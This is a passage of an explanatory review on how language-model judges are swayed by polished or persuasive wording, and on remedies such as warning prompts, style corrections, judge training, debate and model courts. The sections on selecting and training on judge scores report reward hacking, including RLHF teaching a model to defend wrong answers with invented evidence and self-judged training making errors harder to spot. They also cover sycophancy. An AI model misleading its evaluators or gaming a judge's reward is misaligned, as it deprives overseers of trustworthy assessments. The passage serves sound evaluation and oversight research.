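One would expect solving the problem first to help more than this. The judges may not have done it properly, because the prompt only told them to determine their own answer and then required a verdict. They had also already seen the proposed answer and the case for it. A stricter test would collect the judge's answer in a separate prompt before showing it either. Even then, a judge that solves the problem wrongly will reject right answers, and JUPE's judges answered only about half the questions correctly.

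A judge can't work out the answer in advance for an argument like the one about the bus. The nearest equivalent is to ask it, before it sees the argument, what evidence would settle the question "Did the new bus raise shop sales?" A judge that has already written "compare with similar streets" should be less likely to overlook that the argument lacks this comparison.

Hwang and colleagues told a judge of mathematical solutions to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. This weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. The test used one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on one benchmark of 100 problems where the effects were already tiny. The appeal to pity, for example, had raised the average score only from 3.57 to 3.58, so there was almost nothing for the instruction to correct. All the solutions were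 wrong, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the instruction also lowered the scores of correct ones.

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, adding the sentence "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" made the judges less sensitive to hedges and strengtheners, but some of the bias remained.

The prompt that Zhao and colleagues tested goes further than a warning. It tells a model that has received a persuasive message to do four things:

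- identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message;
- explain why those statements should not affect its reasoning;
- rely on the question and its own knowledge;
- make an independent decision, even if the message is persuasive.

Zhao and colleagues say the prompt is meant to help models find unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. Models with this prompt adopted the persuader's answer less often. But on factual questions, the researchers counted only cases in which the model started with the right answer and the persuader argued for a wrong one, so a model that ignored every message would have had a perfect score. The prompt also implies that the message contains misleading statements, which may lead a model to find fault with a good argument. The researchers acknowledge that it can prevent models from changing their minds when they should. The experiment therefore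 can't show whether the prompt improved the models' judgment or only made them less likely to change their answers.

Prompts can sometimes improve discriminability. Singh's prompt, which defined "valid" and "fallacy", raised Llama-3.1-8B's d' from about 2.1 to 3.4. It may have helped more than most warnings do because it told the model what a good argument is, not only what to distrust. This is a guess, because the prompts were tested on different tasks.

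### Asking the judge to reason in writing

Asking judges to reason step by step has had mixed results. It reduced the effect of hedges and strengtheners in the EMBER study, but in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues it tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the persuasive wording appeared in the judge's own justification. The results probably differ because EMBER's judges could reason towards a comparison with the reference answer, whereas the judge in the Hwang experiment had to find the error in a mathematical solution itself and could use the writer's sentences in its reasoning.

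When Cai and colleagues had six JUPE judges reason first, the judges rated right answers as well as wrong ones. The table shows average ratings on a 100-point scale, calculated from the published averages and changes.

| Judging method | Explanation | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | None | 55.5 | 68.5 | 13.0 |
| Direct verdict | Plain | 69.6 | 83.3 | 13.7 |
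| Reasoning first | None | 61.9 | 74.6 | 12.7 |
| Reasoning first | Plain | 73.4 | 85.6 | 12.2 |

Reasoning did not widen the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, so there is no sign that it helped these judges tell them apart. A plain explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers slightly less when the judges reasoned, but those ratings were higher than without reasoning, both before and after the explanation was added.

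### Correcting the scores afterwards

A statistical correction adjusts the results and leaves the judge as it is. It is common on leaderboards, which rank models by how often they win pairwise comparisons. AlpacaEval is a benchmark with a model judge. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a version that estimates how often each model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The same year, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, added a similar correction for length and for markdown headings, lists and bold type.

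The basic idea is to add a style term to the Bradley-Terry model. If γ is a writer's strength, as before, then

log(odds that A beats B) = log γ_A − log γ_B + *s* · *x*,

where *x* is 1 if only A's text is polished, −1 if only B's is, and 0 if both or neither are. For length, *x* would be a measure of how much longer A's text is. The computer estimates the strengths and the style coefficient *s* together from all the verdicts. The corrected ranking then uses only the strengths, as if *x* were always zero.

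Suppose A reasons better than B, with a difference in log strength of 0.4, but writes plainly while B polishes everything. Comparisons with other writers, who sometimes polish and sometimes don't, show that the style term *s* is 0.8. The log-odds that A beats B are then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so A wins about 40% of the time. Setting *s* to zero makes the log-odds 0.4, so A would win about 60% of the time and rank above B.

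The correction doesn't change any individual verdicts, though. If the judge compared A and B 100 times, A still lost about 60 times. The correction implies that A would have won about 20 more comparisons without the effect of style, but it doesn't identify which ones. That is enough for a leaderboard, where only the totals matter, but it doesn't help a student whose essay lost to a more polished one.

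If the judge gives ratings, one can subtract the average style effect from each polished text's score. In the invented two-by-two example, that effect was 1.0 point, so the polished scores of 7.6 and 5.4 become 6.6 and 4.4. The same arguments scored 7.0 and 4.0 in plain wording. The average style effect is now zero, but the good polished arguments score 0.4 too low and the bad ones 0.4 too high. The gap between them is still 2.2 points, so the judge separates good polished arguments from bad ones no better than before. Comparisons between plain and polished texts do become fairer, much as they do with neutralization. The gap between good plain arguments and bad polished ones grows from 1.6 to 2.6 points.

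The correction also depends on an accurate measure of style. Longer answers often contain more evidence, so a correction for length may subtract credit they deserve. Estimating *s* from pairs of answers with identical reasoning would avoid this, because any preference within such a pair must come from the wording or chance.

### Training the judge

Training changes the model's verdicts themselves, so it could in principle improve discriminability where a correction can't. A developer could train a judge on two kinds of minimal pair, using an objective such as

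loss = −log σ(*r*(good) − *r*(bad)) + λ [*r*(plain) − *r*(polished)]²,

where *r* is the judge's score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The first term applies to pairs that differ in reasoning and is small when the good argument scores much higher. The second applies to pairs that differ only in wording and is zero when both get the same score. The constant λ sets how much the second term counts.

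Neither term is enough alone. A judge can satisfy the second term perfectly by giving every text the same score, and OpenReviewer showed how unhelpful that is. The first term can teach the judge to reward polish if the good arguments in the training set are better written, or to punish it if the bad ones are. To prevent this, the training pairs should include both good plain arguments against bad polished ones and good polished arguments against bad plain ones. If the rewriting mistakenly adds evidence to some polished versions, the second term teaches the judge to ignore evidence.

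In the clearest 2026 result, Singh's small fallacy detector became much better at telling good arguments from fallacious ones after training on pairs of the two. But no pair differed only in style, so the result doesn't show that such training stops confident or emotional wording from affecting a judge's verdicts.

Developers also train some models to reason at length before they answer. Zhao and colleagues compared three such models with their reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on made them less likely to abandon a right answer, by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning trace. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step had a smaller effect.

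This test, like the one of the prompt, included only questions that the models had first answered correctly, so either better reasoning or greater reluctance to change could explain the result. The advantage of reasoning was also less consistent on matters of opinion. Tencent's Hunyuan-7B scored 0.53 with reasoning and 0.87 without it when Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, on a scale where higher numbers mean the model moved further towards the persuader's view. With three other persuaders, it scored 0.79 to 0.87 with reasoning and 0.79 to 0.90 without. These models were defending their own answers, and a model trained to reason about somebody else's argument might behave differently.

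## What does this mean for using models to judge human and AI arguments?

A judge's sensitivity to style distorts its verdicts most when one side writes better than the other, as is often the case when people are compared with language models. For example, several model judges preferred GPT-4.1's tidy debate speeches to transcripts of expert debaters speaking aloud. None of the remedies reliably removes the effect of style, so how much it matters depends on what people use the judge for.

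### Human debaters against models

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) ranked people and models both by how persuasive they seemed and by how they fared under formal rules. The debating platform, PERSUASIO, allows six kinds of move, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason and conceding. If one debater claims that the new bus raised shop sales and the other asks why, the first must support the claim or withdraw it. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happens before time or turns run out, the debate is a draw.

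Thirteen computer science students and nine versions of three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The formal ranking was based on wins, losses and draws. For the other ranking, crowdworkers read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater, making 9,702 judgments. Some versions used several agents (separate model calls that proposed and selected sentences), and some of these also retrieved material from a database of political arguments.

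| Debater | Rank for persuasiveness | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with agents and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with agents and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

All nine model versions ranked above all thirteen students for persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, students took four of the top nine places, including first. (The paper's text gives people six of the top ten places, but its table shows five.) Robinson and colleagues conclude that a systematic gap exists between rhetorical fluency and argumentative strength.

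The formal ranking is too weak to support that conclusion. Each model decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a model trained to be agreeable could lose with good arguments, and a stubborn debater could avoid losing despite bad arguments. Each student's formal rank also rests on only about five debates, since there were 36 debates between a student and a model and 12 between two students. If every debate were a coin toss, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one of thirteen students won all five.

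The paper reports no significance tests. The two rankings differ on the order of 38% of pairs of debaters, and two unrelated rankings of 22 debaters would usually differ on 35% to 65% of pairs. There is therefore little sign that the rankings agree, but a noisy formal ranking would give a similar result even if better arguers were also more persuasive.

The result for persuasiveness is much firmer, because every pair of debaters received 42 judgments. But the students were not experts, some said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, and every debate was on the same topic.

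*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and rated it again. Conversations with a model moved agreement about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The figure was 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. After 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

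The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of *accurate* claims. Confident wording did not explain the models' advantage. They used fewer strengtheners and fewer hedges than people did.

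A person in a 14-minute conversation can't check 37 claims, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims (.05). A model judge that reads without checking might have the same problem. Style neutralization wouldn't help, because a careful rewriter keeps every claim. Limiting both sides to the same length would make the contest fairer. The judge could also look up the claims, as the researchers did with an automated system that extracted claims and checked them by web search.

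### Selecting and training on a judge's scores

Developers also use model judges to choose among a model's outputs, so the judge's preferences affect what people read. Suppose a model writes four arguments for each question and the judge keeps the highest-scoring one. Its scores are those from the earlier invented example: 7.6 for good polished arguments, 7.0 for good plain ones, 5.4 for bad polished ones and 4.0 for bad plain ones. One in five arguments is polished, among good and bad ones alike.

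| Questions | Good arguments before selection | Good arguments after | Polished arguments before | Polished arguments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% | 59% | 20% | 39% |
| Harder | 2% | 8% | 20% | 56% |

This judge never prefers a bad argument to a good one, but when arguments are of equal quality, it picks the most polished one. On the harder questions, most sets of four contain no good argument, so the most polished one usually wins. If the developer then trains the model on the winning arguments, the model learns to write more polished arguments, and its scores rise even though its reasoning may hardly improve.

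A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without getting better at what the developer wanted. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) explains that this can happen in models trained to persuade because the training rewards changing a belief without specifying how the model should do so.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment with human judges. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model that predicts people's judgments scores the model being trained. The model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to check each answer against the story. When the reward model was based on general chatbot preferences, training raised people's approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely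 changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that experiment's code. The reward model never received the story, and the model being trained received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text. When they restored the full stories in one of the settings and used a newer model, among other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval can create incentives to mislead.

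The missing text does not explain everything. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, they still saw no reward hacking. However, they counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Accuracy in that run stayed close to chance, which resembles the pattern Wen and colleagues reported.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own judgments. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without a reference answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. A required output format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient.

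The possible damage depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a m*.

The gap therefore can't exceed 1 − *a*. With an initial accuracy of 21%, the limit is 79 points and the gap after training was 74. When the model could reason step by step, its initial accuracy was 84%, the limit was 16 points and the gap was about 9. This is reassuring for tasks that models already do well, but developers often want training to help most with tasks that models do badly.

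In one run, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, while its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 65% to 91%. These figures imply that d', a measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.4 to 0.5, so a lower bar for acceptance doesn't explain the result. The wrong answers had come to look like right ones, and other judges were affected too. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after.

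Zhou found that the wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before, so padding was not the cause. These answers were cleanly structured but contained arithmetic errors. As in JUPE, the benchmark with questions about images, a plausible case seems to have mattered more than rhetoric. Training a model with a judge that ignored style completely could still make the model's mistakes harder to see.

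Making the judge answer first worked far better here than it had in JUPE. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The judge could solve most of these problems, though, so the method may not help with everyday arguments.

### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge that knows less than they do. Researchers hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood in this setting, which would let people or weaker models supervise models whose work they can't check directly. A model can write a smooth case that the bus raised sales without mentioning comparable streets, but its opponent can point out the omission. The judge then only has to decide whether the first model's reply answers the objection.

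A debater arguing for a false answer may have some advantages. Inventing a claim often takes fewer words than refuting it, so equal word limits could favour the less honest side. The true answer may also be more complicated than the false one. If the judge can't check the facts, it may choose whichever account sounds more plausible.

An early study by Khan and colleagues (2024) had an optimistic title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The study's human judges couldn't read the whole story behind each question, but according to Chandna and colleagues, they had several other sources of information for checking an argument. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on human judgments from that study, but gave it none of those sources. The model could assess only whether an argument sounded right, so the benefits of debate may depend on what else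 the judge can see.

Zhou also cites Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found that weak judges of stronger models did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. That advantage could come partly from seeing both arguments side by side, so it doesn't by itself show that truth is easier to defend. In the earlier worked case, a judge that saw each polished argument alone was right 72.5% of the time, and the best possible bar would have raised that only to 76%. If the same judge saw one good and one bad polished argument together and picked the stronger, it would be right 84% of the time, even though neither side had replied to the other.

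Debate should therefore beat consultancy even if the debaters' rebuttals don't help. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare debates with pairs of opposing cases that don't respond to each other. The 84% figure also rests on the assumption that both sides are equally well written, which is more likely when the same model argues both.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the 2025 study of models' own beliefs, found that models were more persuasive when defending their own views, but that their arguments against those views were rated higher in quality. If models often believe what is true, the first result supports the hope that debate favors the truth, while the second counts against it.

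### Advocates before a model court

Courts also hear both sides before they decide, and a good judge has to be open to persuasion without always siding with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this balance with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in all of them, so neither outcome was clearly wrong.

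Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. For each trial, the researchers drew a case and an argument for each party, always from two different advocates, and asked a model judge to decide. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of advocacy. They tested 20 judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

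The choice of advocate affected the outcome. Averaged across all pairings, the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. Chance alone would produce about 54%, because the measure always counts whichever advocate won more often. In the most unequal pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of cases.

Two further tests help to explain these figures. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided the case without any arguments, then decided it again after reading one argument for the side it had rejected.

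| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most unequal pairing | Results that changed with the order | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

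GPT-5 nano probably couldn't tell which of two arguments was stronger, even though it looks like the judge least affected by advocacy in the first column. One argument changed 82% of its verdicts, and more than half of its results depended on the order. Debate may not help a weak judge, because hearing the other side helps only a judge that can compare the two.

Hearing both sides may still make a model judge less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its first verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy and argue that having two competing parties largely removes it because there is no single user to please.

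### Was it the law or the prose?

An advocate may win because it finds a better legal point or because it presents the same point better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself. One copy received a summary of the arguments from the real case, and the other received only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | GPT-4o's wins with the original arguments | GPT-5.1's wins with the original arguments |
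|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

The copy with the original arguments won more often in all eight comparisons. Only the 68% result was statistically significant by itself, but Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. This overstates the evidence because it treats the comparisons as independent. The numbers of trials suggest that the four judges saw the same sets of arguments, so one lucky set could have influenced all four. The combined results were significant for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.1.

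This is modest evidence that the substance of an argument persuades model judges, and it makes sense that the weaker advocate gained more from the help. But substance doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between advocates. When all four advocates received the original arguments, the most unequal pairings stayed about as unequal as before. DeepSeek 3.1 still gave the stronger advocate about 90% of its verdicts. The remaining difference could come from style, from how fully each advocate developed its points, or from points it added. Nobody rewrote the same legal points in plainer or more polished prose, so the study can't measure the effect of style directly.

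Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments but agreed on only 100, little better than chance, so expert opinion didn't settle the question either. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The model judges may have responded to something the graduates considered unimportant, or detected weaknesses the graduates missed.

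### Which uses can tolerate a more lenient judge?

In the worked case, polish lowered the judge's bar for acceptance but hardly changed its ability to tell good arguments from bad. If every writer polishes, the user can correct for this by raising the pass mark. Raising it enough to restore the original bar would make the judge accept about 81% of good polished arguments and 29% of bad ones, almost the same as the 80% and 30% it accepted in plain wording. When a developer grades only the answers of similar models, all the answers are often polished.

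A single pass mark is unfair when only some writers polish their arguments. If half of each group's arguments are good, this judge passes 55% of the plain ones and 67.5% of the polished ones. Having a model polish an essay would therefore raise a student's chance of passing by 12.5 percentage points without improving the reasoning. The same problem arises whenever people and models compete on one scale.

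A lenient judge can serve as a first filter if a person checks everything it accepts, because a few extra bad arguments only take up that person's time. It is riskier as the last check before someone publishes a claim or refuses an application. Excessive strictness is a more serious fault in a first filter, because nobody would see the good arguments it rejects. Many judges, for example, reject hedged answers too readily.

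A judge's leniency doesn't affect pairwise rankings, but polish can, by making one side's arguments seem stronger. Judging is hardest in training, because the writer adapts to the judge. In Zhou's experiment, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a stricter passing threshold can't fix.

A court also compares two sides, and the main threat there is unequal advocates. Giving both parties the same advocate model would remove much of that inequality, but the order of the arguments would still decide some cases. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, reversing the order changed at least 11% of results for every judge. A court that used a model judge could run each case in both orders and leave the decision to a person whenever the verdicts differed.
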